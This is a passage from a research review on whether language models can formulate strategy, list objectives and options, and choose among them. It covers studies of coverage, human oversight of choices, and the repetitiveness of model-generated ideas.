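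The historical examples also set a very high standard for comparing a model with an ordinary analyst, which is the choice a client faces. Nearly every educated person in 1633 would have failed the Galileo test. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the example of flight because the unpopular belief turned out to be correct, and that it is hard to tell beforehand whether such a belief is ahead of its time or deluded.

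### What would count as a counterexample

Felin and Holweg say an AI system would show one sign of real reasoning if it solved problems unlike any in its training text. The AI researcher François Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC to test this, and they cite it as an example. They consider formulating the right problem, as the Wrights did, a higher ability. Because they allow that random variation may occasionally produce something new, a single success by chance would not count as reasoning. They also note that future systems might acquire the abilities the paper describes as human.

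McBride's standard for a breakthrough is a true idea that nobody has written down and that contradicts several accepted beliefs at once. Examples are Einstein's special relativity and the first iPhone, which went against the industry's views on keyboards, removable batteries, operating systems, plastic screens and fast mobile networks. McBride grants that anyone can tell a model to reject conventional wisdom, but argues that they would need to know which part to reject. On this basis the paper concludes that "LLMs, in their current architecture, will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs".

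Results from 2026 have made the scientific half of that conclusion outdated. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). By July someone using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was very quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force, which makes it hard to dismiss as luck. In October Alman and Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* refuted two standard assumptions about how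 fast computers can solve certain problems, using a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced.

All three results contradicted something that specialists had long conjectured or assumed. Each overturned less than relativity did, but McBride thought language models were mostly hopeless at producing new ideas that contradict even one established belief. The paper describes earlier successes in mathematics as recombinations of known patterns. A defender could say the same of these results, but that defense is too broad because it would also cover the iPhone, which McBride describes as several unlikely ideas combined in one product.

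Models have also largely passed the test that Felin and Holweg named. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on later versions of the puzzles. The model scored 95.8% on the second version. On the third, it scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. These results leave Felin and Holweg's higher standard largely untested, since people had posed the mathematical problems long before and had designed the puzzles. The AI research tasks on which Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed experts also came with their goals set.

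The strategic half of McBride's conclusion is harder to judge. McBride cites a 2022 study in which algorithms matched or beat investors on average but missed the extreme winners. Many models in the Kickstarter tournament did well at finding the biggest winners, but they chose from a list and did not have to invent a strategy.

Another advantage of mathematics over strategy is that proofs can be checked, so developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, including ones that nobody has written before. No automatic grader can tell whether a clinic should have hired the nurse. Training on such questions has to rely more on which answers people like, and people tend to like advice that sounds modern and reasonable. The same model could disprove a famous conjecture and still give every company the same advice, to differentiate. *Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts in its introduction that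 adoption will depend on whether organizations can verify an AI system's work as well as on what the system can do.

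## The case for letting AI propose and people choose

A third group of researchers accepts much of what both sides say. They want language models to add options and considerations, while people set the question, structure the objectives and decide. The clinic manager would identify long waits as the problem, list the clinic's other objectives, ask a model for ways to shorten waits, and then choose. A fashionable but unsuitable suggestion should do little harm, because the manager can reject it.

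Simon and Siebert reached this view in *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (2025) after testing how well a model states the objectives of a decision. Siebert says generative AI "should augment, not replace, expert judgment" in *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), a release from INFORMS, the professional association for operations research.

Some sceptics reach nearly the same conclusion. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina found that models gave almost every company the same strategic advice, and they tell leaders to use models to expand their options rather than to choose among them. The founder of VSTRAT, which sells AI strategy software, recalls in Strategic Management Explorer that AI once took about an hour to produce a strategy comparable to a week's work by a team of MBA students. The founder still thinks AI should help formulate a strategy but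 never finish it.

### Why divide the work this way

People recognize good ideas more easily than they recall them, as Bond and colleagues found with the MBA students' objectives. If options work the same way, a manager who would never have thought of reminder calls can still see their merit once a model lists them. The model can help in this way even if it can't pick the best of its own suggestions.

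Another reason for people to choose is that the weights in a value model record what the decision maker wants. A model can't learn from text about other clinics how much this one would give up to spare its staff. In a debate summarized in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman says she thinks AI is unlikely to replace human strategists where formulating the problem depends on context, goals and values. In the same debate, Mari Sako compares strategy to professional work that moves from diagnosis through inference to treatment. Sako expects AI to help with diagnosis and some of the inference, but thinks treatment, which means fitting a decision to the case and carrying it out, will be the hardest part to automate. The sociologist James Evans would use AI to bring out disagreements within an organization, because strategy needs several perspectives and a single recommendation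 hides them.

These arguments support human control of some steps more than others. To choose an option, the clinic must decide how much it values shorter waits and predict how much each option would shorten them. Only the clinic can make the value judgment, but a model may make the better prediction. In the Kickstarter tournament, the best models beat managers at a prediction task.

### How well a model lists objectives

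Simon and Siebert used six decision analyses from the journal *Decision Analysis* as their benchmark. The analyses covered evacuating large buildings, appraising junior soldiers, military energy, cybersecurity, automated driving and early drug development. For each decision, they asked GPT-4o Mini for objectives in a simple prompt, worded differently from the published paper so that the model would be less likely to repeat it. A second, more detailed prompt defined nine properties of a good set of objectives and told the model to leave out means objectives.

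This produced twelve sets. Both researchers scored every set from 1 to 7 on each property, and their scores agreed closely. At least one author of each published analysis then reviewed the scores.

| Property | What it requires | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Everyone concerned can follow the objectives | 6.25 |
| Controllable | The choice of alternative affects each objective | 5 |
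| Measurable | Each objective has a clear measure | 5 |
| Operational | Analysts can get the information they need to score it | 5 |
| Essential | Every objective on the list matters to the choice | 3 |
| Nonredundant | The set counts nothing twice | 3 |
| Complete | The set covers everything that might reasonably affect the choice | 2.75 |
| Decomposable | Analysts can score each objective separately and combine the results | 2.75 |
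| Concise | The set groups similar objectives together | 2 |

Most of the objectives were reasonable individually, but they made poor sets. Eleven of the twelve sets contained exactly 20 objectives, whatever the decision. Neither set for evacuating buildings mentioned the risk to rescuers, so an analyst who used them would see no difference between a plan that sends firefighters up a burning tower and an otherwise equal plan that keeps them out. The sets for automated driving left out speed and comfort but included response time, which is mainly a means to safety.

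Completeness scores varied widely around the median, from 1.5 for building evacuation to 6 for military energy. Simon and Siebert suggest that the model did well on energy because the published objectives came from public documents, which its training text probably included. If they are right, a model's list of objectives is most complete when the client could have looked them up.

The detailed instructions made little difference. They raised 15 of 54 scores, ten of them by only half a point, and lowered six. The model largely failed to follow the instruction to leave out means objectives.

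The comparison was demanding because experienced analysts had worked on every published list. Simon and Siebert didn't score lists written by ordinary managers, so the medians don't show whether a manager would do better without the model. Ralph Keeney, who wrote the evacuation study, called both of the model's lists for it "better than most individuals could create", but he thought neither was fit for a quality decision analysis, which should evaluate alternatives only on fundamental objectives.

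### What expert help repairs

Simon and Siebert tried two ways to improve the lists for cybersecurity and drug development. In stepwise prompting, they gave the model nine techniques analysts use to draw objectives out of people, such as writing a wish list for an ideal alternative. In critique and revision, they told the model what was wrong with its first list, without giving the answer, and asked for another.

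Each technique helped a little, and the two together helped more, cutting both lists to six objectives. The score for avoiding redundancy rose from 2 to 5 for cybersecurity and from 2.5 to 5 for drug development. Completeness changed little, rising from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity and falling from 5 to 4.5 for drug development. In this small sample, expert criticism was much better at removing unnecessary objectives than at finding missing ones.

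GPT-4o Mini was a small, cheap model from 2024, far weaker than those of December 2026, but Simon and Siebert found broadly the same faults when they repeated some requests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2. Gemini wrote shorter lists, but five of its six objectives for military energy were about using less energy or cleaner energy, and none were about cost or the safety of personnel. Gemini 2.5 Pro also made the best forecasts in the Kickstarter tournament, so a model can predict outcomes well and still leave out important objectives.

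In May 2026, *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins*, a release from Siebert's institution, MCI, repeated the conclusions of the 2025 study. More recent research has turned to an earlier step, working out what the question is. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Models for Statistical Problem Formulation*, point out that most tests of models on data work specify the target of the analysis in advance, whereas real users arrive with informal goals. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a model can decide what the clinic should ask.

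Simon and Siebert recommend a procedure with four steps:

1. People write down their own objectives, and a model writes a separate list. People should go first, so that the model's ideas don't anchor theirs.
2. People merge the two lists, keeping an objective found on only one of them if it is essential and repeats nothing.
3. The model improves the wording and measurability of each objective. People then group similar objectives and remove means objectives.
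4. The decision makers check the whole set against the decision they face.

Simon and Siebert demonstrate the procedure on military energy. Merging nine human objectives with twelve from the model left nine, which people then edited down to six. Two of the merged objectives, protecting the supply from hostile interference and reducing the logistical burden, had come only from the model. People folded the first into a broader objective about vulnerability and dropped the second because other objectives already covered its effects. The model's additions thus changed the final list very little. Because Simon and Siebert invented the human list for the demonstration, the example illustrates the procedure but doesn't test it.

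### Which decisions an organization can hand over

How much discretion to give a model is a separate question from how well it lists alternatives. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, by Csaszar, Lee, Zemsky and Zenger, describes two ladders, one for the reasoning a task demands and one for the freedom an organization gives the model. The reasoning ladder has four levels and extends a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

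| Level | Question | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | What will happen if this continues? | Forecasting next winter's waits from past years |
| 2. Intervention | What happens if we take a familiar action? | Estimating how much another nurse would shorten waits |
| 3. Counterfactual | What would happen if we tried something new to us? | Overbooking appointments, as airlines overbook seats |
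| 4. New causal model | What would make a very different outcome possible? | Redesigning care so that most patients need no visit |

To move from predicting outcomes to changing them, analysts have to separate cause from correlation. The delivery company DoorDash might notice that customers with coupons order more, then send coupons to everyone. If coupons change only some customers' behavior, the company would waste money on the rest.

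At the third level, models can look for comparisons in other industries, and people judge whether the comparisons hold. *Can AI Do Strategy?* supports this division largely by argument. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, an experimental INSEAD working paper, separates finding an analogy from matching it correctly to the problem, and reports a trade-off between people and models. A poor match can cause harm. For example, an airline that overbooks can usually put a passenger on a later flight, but a clinic that overbooks may leave a sick patient in the waiting room.

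The ladder of delegation has four tiers, which resemble the stages of a strategist's career. An analyst gathers information, an associate proposes options within a frame others have set, a unit manager makes recurring decisions under fixed limits, and a chief executive makes major commitments. When AI proposes and people choose, the model has the associate's role.

Csaszar and three coauthors expect AI's move from proposing to choosing to depend on four conditions, none of which is depth of reasoning. The organization must be able to score decisions credibly and repeatedly, limit or reverse mistakes, state what a good result is, and hold someone accountable. They expect AI to take over first where its performance is easiest to measure, as happened in stock trading once machines had a verified record.

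Under these conditions, the clinic could let software choose the time of day for reminder calls. The clinic could judge the results each day by counting missed appointments, and a bad week would do little harm. Hiring a nurse is harder to delegate because the clinic rarely does it, waits months for the result and never sees what would have happened otherwise. Even a good measure can mislead, since software that also controlled bookings could reduce missed appointments by turning away the patients most likely to miss them.

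The two ladders keep people in charge for different reasons. In the ladder of reasoning, Csaszar and his coauthors leave problem framing to people because they think people do it and machines don't. In the ladder of delegation, people keep making decisions only until organizations can check a machine's decisions well enough, so the division of labor could be temporary. Csaszar and his coauthors keep both ladders because they don't know whether AI will advance in strategy by learning to reason about causes or by some other route.

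### What happens when a model helps frame the problem

A randomized trial at the business school INSEAD, with 305 MBA students, offers a practical reason for people to frame the problem themselves. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports that students listed more alternatives with help from a language model. The help also reduced their strategic focus when it began with formulating the problem, but no such loss appeared when the model helped only with generating and evaluating ideas.

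*LLMs in Strategic Decision Making* (Kim, Lin and Wu, 2024), registered in February 2024, appears to describe the same trial. Under the plan, students would read a short case about a company with falling profits, identify possible causes, list strategic options and pick the best. One group would work without a model, another would use one for both causes and options, and the third would use one only for options. Coders who did not know each student's group would classify each option as strategic, such as leaving a market, or operational, such as negotiating a lower price with a supplier. "Focus" therefore probably refers to the share of options that were strategic.

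The share of strategic options can fall even as their number rises. Four out of five is 80%, while five out of eight is about 63%. Longer lists alone do not readily explain the trial's result, though, because students who used the model only after formulating the problem kept their focus. INSEAD's summary gives no effect sizes, so it does not show whether the extra options made up for the loss.

The researchers suggest that the model's account of the problem anchored the later search. If the clinic manager reads in a model's output that poor scheduling causes the long waits, the manager may list eight ways to improve scheduling and never think of calling patients. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing them. The registration doesn't identify the model, but its date suggests that the students used one from early 2024 or before.

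*No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) also found no benefit from using models at this stage. It compared 280 frames of design problems, written either without a model or with one used in one of three ways, and the models did not improve the quality of the frames. Participants took about 23 minutes on average without a model and between 21 and 28 minutes with one. Both experiments show that help from the models of the time did not make people better at framing problems, but they don't show that people frame problems well.

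### Two premises that could fail

The division of labor depends on models listing options well and on people choosing better than models do. The clinic's scores from the first section show how the two premises combine. Without help, the manager hires the nurse, worth 0.62, and misses reminder calls, worth 0.71. Let *q* be the chance that the model's suggestions include reminder calls, and *p* the chance that the manager then picks them. Let *d* be the chance that the longer list leads the manager to pick scheduling software, worth 0.55, instead of the nurse. The expected gain from consulting the model is

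0.09*qp* − 0.07*d*

With *q* at 0.5, *p* at 0.6 and *d* at 0.1, the gain is 0.020. If *p* falls to 0.3 and *d* rises to 0.25, consulting the model leads to a loss of about 0.004, even though its list is as good as before. A bad suggestion takes time to read, and it also does harm if the manager might choose it.

Some evidence suggests that neither premise should be taken for granted. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 1,053 first-year students, run by a collaboration that included researchers at OpenAI. The students had 45 minutes to recommend ways for a university to interest its alumni in its merchandise shop. Each class received access to GPT-4o, a short training in causal reasoning, both or neither.

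GPT-4o raised scores by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from 2.09 without either form of help, and increased the number of ideas in each answer, but left their diversity largely unchanged. The causal training increased diversity but did not raise scores, partly because the raters marked down answers with unusual solutions. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may offer more variety. But the raters' behavior is a problem for the second premise whatever the model, because a longer list is of little use if the people choosing from it penalize unusual options.

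Help from a model may also fail to improve a person's choice. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (2026), 348 people judged which of two start-ups would be more successful. Using a language model led them to consider a broader range of factors but to think less deeply about each one, and it did not significantly change their accuracy. It also increased information overload and left people feeling less ownership of their analysis. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it gives no evidence that considering more factors automatically leads to better choices.

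In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, summarized by Asirvatham and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together helped mainly with creating content and hurt mainly with making decisions. This supports having AI list the options and keeping the choice as a separate step, but it doesn't settle whether a person or the model should choose. If the model is the better judge, having a person choose lowers the quality of the result.

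Someone who rejects the second premise could still want people to decide, because an organization needs a person who is accountable for the outcome. That is a reason to have a person approve the nurse's contract, but it doesn't show that the person will pick the right option.

### Where the three positions part

The most basic disagreement is over whether a model's list includes the options that matter or mainly the popular ones. Both the optimists' case and the case for a division of labor depend on the list including the good options.

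Optimists and advocates of a division of labor disagree about whether a model can compare options and weight objectives soundly enough to make the choice itself. The Kickstarter results favor the optimists on prediction, but that tournament had only one objective. A related question is whether a model's recommendation stays the same when the wording changes but the facts do not.

Dividing the work also requires people to see what they are approving, so the draft must disclose the assumptions behind its recommendation, such as that the clinic can find a nurse to hire. The optimists' case also depends on how much missing options and poor weights lower the quality of the final recommendation. A missing option that would barely have improved the result is no reason to reject their case.

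The remaining question is whether reviewers notice when a draft leaves out the best option. It matters most to those who want people to make the final choice.

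## Whether AI-written option lists cover what matters

Nobody has a complete list of ways to shorten a clinic's waiting times, so nobody can directly measure what share of the options a model's draft includes. Researchers instead compare the draft with a list written by experts or with people's answers to the same request, or they count the distinct ideas that repeated requests produce. Each method can make a model look better or worse than it is.

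### Substitutes for a complete list

Simon and Siebert found GPT-4o Mini's objectives incomplete by comparing them with expert lists, and the same method works for alternatives. But experts leave things out too. If a model suggests reminder calls and the experts didn't think of them, the suggestion earns no credit. A model that saw the experts' list in training will also score too high. Expert lists take a lot of work to write, so the tests stay small.

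Researchers can also check a model's list against recorded human answers, which are plentiful. Thousands of people have asked online forums which laptop to buy, for example, and the model's list may or may not include a product named in the replies. But most requests get only a few replies, often from people who may just be naming the laptop they own. A match shows that the model agrees with the forum, but the forum may be wrong.

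A researcher can send the same request many times and count the distinct ideas that come back. This method needs no reference answers, so it works on any topic. However, a useless idea raises the count as much as a good one, and the count doesn't fall when an excellent option is missing from every run.

Counting also requires a rule for when two ideas are the same. Many studies use embeddings, which turn each text into a long list of numbers. Two texts get a similarity score close to 1 when their numbers follow nearly the same pattern. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) shows that these scores can mislead. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit every day scored only 0.37 because the wording differed. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking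 and an app. Models write more uniformly than people, so embeddings tend to exaggerate how alike the models' ideas are.

### Finding where product advice goes wrong

*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) used recorded answers to measure coverage separately from the other ways a recommendation can fail. Its example is a parent who wants a car with six seats for at most $20,000, would accept an SUV or a minivan, and prefers lower running costs. Dividing the model's answer into parts shows where a bad recommendation went wrong.

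| Part of the answer | In the car example | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | The family needs six seats and has $20,000 | The model leaves out the budget |
| Added beliefs | The family may drive in snow | The model presents this guess as something the parent said |
| Constraints | At least six seats, at most $20,000 | The model lowers the minimum to five seats |
| Preferences | Lower running costs | The model treats the preference as a requirement |
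| Candidates | The cars the model names | The model names no suitable car |
| Final pick | The car the model recommends | The model names a suitable car but picks an unsuitable one |

The model should also drop any candidate that breaks a constraint before it picks one. The framework lists 19 possible failures across these steps. Early mistakes can exclude whole groups of options. If the model turns "SUV or minivan" into "SUV only", it rules out every minivan before it lists any cars. Similarly, asking which scheduling package to buy rules out hiring a nurse.

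Breaking a stated constraint is the easiest failure to prove. The researchers checked 3,129 car recommendations from seven models for requests that specified a drivetrain or transmission. They confirmed that 34 recommendations violated the requirement and 356 met it. Half of the confirmed violations came from the small Mistral-14B (2025), and none came from GPT-5 (2025) or Claude Opus. They put the other 2,739 recommendations in a category for unknown and other cases, so the true number of violations could be higher.

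To measure coverage, the researchers used requests for advice that people posted on Reddit in early 2019. Llama-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, wrote three lists of 20 products for each request, and they merged these into one list of up to 40. A request counted as covered if the list included at least one product named in the Reddit replies. The model then chose from its own list three times.

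| Requests | Covered by the first 10 candidates | Covered by 40 candidates | Community product chosen, when covered | Community product chosen, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 176 for laptops | 85.8% | 95.5% | 47.0% | 44.9% |
| 171 for cars | 59.6% | 76.6% | 26.5% | 20.3% |
| 49 for headphones | 49.0% | 57.1% | 39.3% | 22.4% |

The last column is coverage at 40 candidates multiplied by the rate of choice when covered. For headphones, coverage was the larger problem, because 43% of the lists contained none of the community's products. For laptops, only 4.5% of the lists contained none, but when a list did include one of the community's products, the model chose something else about half the time.

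The separate choosing step added little. Always taking the first product on the list would have matched the community in 36% of laptop requests, 25% of car requests and 16% of headphone requests. The differences between these rates and those for the model's own choices are within the range of chance.

Laptops may score so well because people recommend fewer different ones. The replies to 800 laptop requests contained 737 distinct names, compared with 1,681 for 800 car requests. On a computer hardware forum, where requests are more specialized, Llama-70B's coverage was only 18.6% in an audited count. Options in staffing or legal decisions are rarely as standardized as laptops, so the 95.5% is a poor guide to professional work.

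Newer models did better on headphones but not on laptops. GPT-5.4 (March 2026) covered 65.3% of headphone requests, 80.7% of car requests and 90.3% of laptop requests. Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) covered 75.5% of headphone requests.

All these percentages depend on references that contain errors. The software that extracted product names from the replies also picked up fragments such as "Sony is" and products that nobody had recommended. An AI assistant audited the 197 headphone references and classed 71 as fragments or non-products. Counting only endorsed products and confirmed matches reduced the number of headphone requests that Llama-70B covered from 28 of 49 to 13. Other errors made coverage look too low. For one request, GPT-5.4 got no credit for choosing a pair of Sony headphones that a reply had endorsed, because the stored references included only a different Sony model.

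### Why a mismatch is not an error

A model that recommends a Honda Odyssey when the forum suggested a Toyota Sienna isn't necessarily wrong, since both may suit the family. Forum users may favor familiar brands. A request for a "large and cheap" car also doesn't specify how much more the family would pay for extra space, so reasonable recommendations can weight size and price differently.

Hallak and colleagues tested whether six models would switch from their own car recommendations to cars from the community's replies. They showed each model both cars without revealing where either came from, and presented every pair in both orders. The models chose the community's car both times in only 1.9% to 6.5% of disagreements. In a smaller test on laptops, the rate was 11.0% for GPT-5.4 and 10.2% for Opus 4.8.

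Most mismatches therefore had some cause other than the model overlooking a car it would have ranked higher. The original recommendations may still be poor, because the same model, with the same blind spots, judged them. The small Llama-8B had the lowest rate, 1.9%, and in a quarter of trials it chose whichever car came first.

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on a model's approval. It offered people and models a compromise or a reframed option as a way out of moral dilemmas. People chose these options about equally often whether GPT-5 or people had written them (62.2% and 60.4%). Fifteen models chose them 82.0% of the time when GPT-5 had written them and 41.0% when people had. The two sets covered different dilemmas, so the options may have differed in quality, but the gap between the models' two rates is large.

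Hallak and colleagues also found signs that a model can leave out a product even when the request points toward it. For 69 car requests where Llama-70B's list lacked a particular community car, they compared the probability Llama-70B assigned to that car's name with and without the request. In 28 cases, the request made the name more probable, but not enough to get it onto the list. A longer list or a different prompt might include such options.

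Another of their tests bears on the sceptics' claim that models return the popular answer whatever the client's situation. GPT-5.4 chose between two similarly popular cars, one of which the community had named. If the model ignored the request, it would answer the same way whether it saw the real request or someone else's. It picked the community's car 45.7% of the time with the real request and 15.4% with someone else's. Most of the gain came from cases where it had picked neither car when shown the wrong request.

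### Why separate runs and separate models repeat each other

If a list may have missed a good option, a natural response is to ask again, or to ask another model. This helps only if the new answer differs from the old one. Suppose there are ten ways to shorten waits, and a run suggests option *i* first with probability pᵢ. The expected number of different first suggestions in N runs is

Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ)

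If a model is equally likely to suggest any of ten options first, ten runs produce an average of about 6.5 different first suggestions. If one option has a probability of 82% and the others 2% each, the average is about 2.6. The model can suggest all ten options in both cases, but in the second case most runs repeat the most likely one.

Deng and colleagues propose two mechanisms that narrow a model's ideas. The first is the loss of what they call knowledge partitioning. Each person knows a small, idiosyncratic part of what people collectively know, so a birdwatcher and a software engineer start looking for ideas in different places. Training combines text from millions of people into one model, and further training on averaged preferences narrows it, so every run starts from roughly the same place.

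The second mechanism is fixation, in which early ideas steer later ones. It affects people because memory works by association, and models because each new word depends on the text so far. If the first option on a list is scheduling software, the later options may also be kinds of software.

In a test of this account, 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o (2024) each proposed ten fitness products, one at a time. The researchers sorted every idea by its area of fitness, the psychological need it served and the form of the product, rather than using embeddings. These categories allow 810 combinations, of which the people's ideas covered 208 and GPT-4o's covered 89.

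The gap came from differences between sessions. Within a session, people and GPT-4o added new categories at almost the same rate, about one per idea out of a possible three. But the first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 of the 28 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for the first ideas of ten GPT-4o sessions. Those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model from 2026, covered 4.2. Ten identical ideas would have covered 3, so almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sessions started with ideas in the same categories.

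In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries based on real chatbot conversations. The average similarity between a model's responses to the same query was above 0.8 for 79% of model-query pairs. Responses from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the model Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

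These scores come from embeddings, so any two answers to the same question will look somewhat alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of response pairs scored above 0.8 even when they answered the same prompt with different ideas. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared prompt explains only part of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. Of these, 80.5% compared time to a river, but the collection also contained 36 other comparisons. The models can produce less common ideas, which suggests that better prompts could bring them out.

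Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original study had no human baseline. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, provide one for three creative tasks. They compute the ratio

ρ = (1 − κ_model) / (1 − κ_human)

where κ is the average similarity of two answers from the same source. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all fell below 1 on short stories, on advertising slogans and on unusual uses for everyday objects. The lowest score was 0.18, for GPT-5.4's slogans.

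Of the three tasks, finding unusual uses is the closest to listing options. When Azad and Baten counted how often two answers expressed the same use, instead of using embeddings, the ratios were 0.72 for Claude, 0.87 for GPT-5.4 and 0.94 for Gemini. A model can repeat itself a lot even when its ratio is near 1. If two people gave the same use 3% of the time and two runs of a model did so 9% of the time, the ratio would be 0.94.

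### One broad list or many different ones

A clinic manager who wants a complete list of options doesn't need it to differ from the lists other clinics get. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, separates variety within a single response from variety across repeated responses, and reports that current models tend to offer variety within a response by giving up variety across responses. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain, for example, should see a broad range of treatments, including medicines and therapy, but the facts about drug interactions and dangerous doses should be the same in every answer.

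Most of the evidence on repetition concerns variety across runs, so it is weaker evidence about any one client's list. In the fitness experiment, a single GPT-4o session explored about as widely as a single person did. The evidence is more relevant to second opinions, because a second run that starts from the same place is unlikely to find what the first one missed.

It also matters to firms that compete by being different. Azad and Baten estimate the cost with a simple model. If X other people use the same AI system, and Δ is the amount by which its answers are more alike than people's, each user loses the following share of the value of being distinctive:

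1 − e^(−XΔ)

The loss for the systems they tested is 12% to 28% with one other user and 73% to 96% with ten. These percentages are only illustrative, because the formula treats a similarity score as if it were the chance of colliding with a rival.

### What widens a list

Deng and colleagues tested a remedy for each of their mechanisms. To make sessions start in different places, they randomly assigned each one an ordinary person's perspective from a large collection, such as that of a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. This raised GPT-4o's total from 89 combinations to 208, the same as the people's total. Assigning the perspectives of famous figures from the fitness industry raised it only to 164, perhaps because a model's associations with such people overlap.

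To reduce fixation, the researchers prompted the model in steps. It first wrote ten short titles, then revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and finally described each idea in full. People followed a similar procedure for comparison. The table gives results for 83 people or sessions per group, each producing ten ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Distinct combinations in the whole group | New categories per idea within a session |
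|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 1.02 |
| People, stepwise | 184 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, stepwise | 152 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4o, stepwise with assigned perspectives | 240 | 1.07 |

A manager who wants one broad list would do best with the stepwise prompt alone, which produced 1.35 new categories per idea. Assigning a perspective suits a company that runs many sessions and pools the results, because it gives a session a new starting point, though the session then tends to stay near it. The experiment counted categories but did not rate the ideas, so the 240 combinations may include many that nobody would want to buy.

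Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) found in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* that planning also makes the output of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more varied. They had the models write stories, slogans and unusual uses for objects, and measured variety as the average distance between responses, where 0 means identical. Telling a model to stand out from other likely responses raised the distance by 0.04 to 0.06 and used about 10% more text.

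Combining that instruction with a plan had a much larger effect. The model first named five broad directions, and the researchers divided the responses evenly among them. The distance rose by 0.13 for Gemini, 0.17 for GPT-5.4 and 0.25 for Claude. GPT-5.4 used about 60% more text than with a plain request. On average, seven or eight responses from a planned set were spread as widely across types of idea as all 150 responses to a plain request. Automatic quality scores did not fall, though no person rated the results. At the clinic, the directions might be staffing, opening hours, technology and patients' behavior, which would lead fairly naturally to reminder calls.

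Prompts based on elaborate creativity methods seem to offer little beyond a blunt instruction. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 81 design problems, using 25 prompts. Short prompts that told the model to go beyond the obvious raised novelty more than most of the prompts based on established methods such as SCAMPER, a checklist for modifying an existing idea. Novelty was measured as distance from the answers to ordinary prompts, so an absurd suggestion could score well. The models gave their most conventional answers to problems about services, which are the most similar to the clinic's.

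The prompts also did not make the five models differ much from each other, since all of them leaned toward digital technology. Longer lists were not always more varied. Qwen's lists averaged about 20 ideas and Llama's about nine, but Qwen's ideas were closer together, with an average distance of 0.40 compared with 0.49.

Another technique has the model state probabilities. In the version that *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reproduces, the prompt asks for several responses drawn at random from everything the model might write, each with an estimate of how likely it is. This is meant to get the model to describe the full range of its possible answers instead of only the most typical ones.

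In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking for answers with stated probabilities did no better overall than asking for all the answers at once. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with stated probabilities. The small Llama 8B did slightly better with stated probabilities, at 93.8% against 92.4%.

Repeating the client's facts doesn't seem to help either. When Hallak and colleagues began Llama-70B's answers with a list of facts from the request, its agreement with the community's car recommendations fell from 22.9% to 22.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

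The case for consulting several models is mixed. Jiang and colleagues measured high similarity between models, which suggests that a second model often repeats the first. But when Hallak and colleagues compared six models, GPT-5 had the best coverage for cars, Llama-70B for laptops and Claude Opus for headphones. A combined list would cover at least as many requests as the best single list, and more if the models miss different products.

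### What would settle the question

Most tests of remedies measured variety, which doesn't show whether the lists now include a good option that had been missing. The coverage tests come closer to showing this, but they count a product as a success because somebody on a forum named it. The parking study by Gettys and colleagues avoided both problems because other people rated the pooled ideas.

A similar study of AI would use real professional decisions, such as how to staff a clinic or whether to settle a lawsuit. Experienced analysts and current models would each list options from the same request. The researchers would pool the options, and specialists would rate them without knowing who had suggested them. The main measure would be how often each list included at least one of the best options, reported separately for a single request, a stepwise prompt and several models combined. The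 study should also record how serious each omission is, since leaving out a treatment can harm a patient, while leaving out a pair of headphones does little harm.

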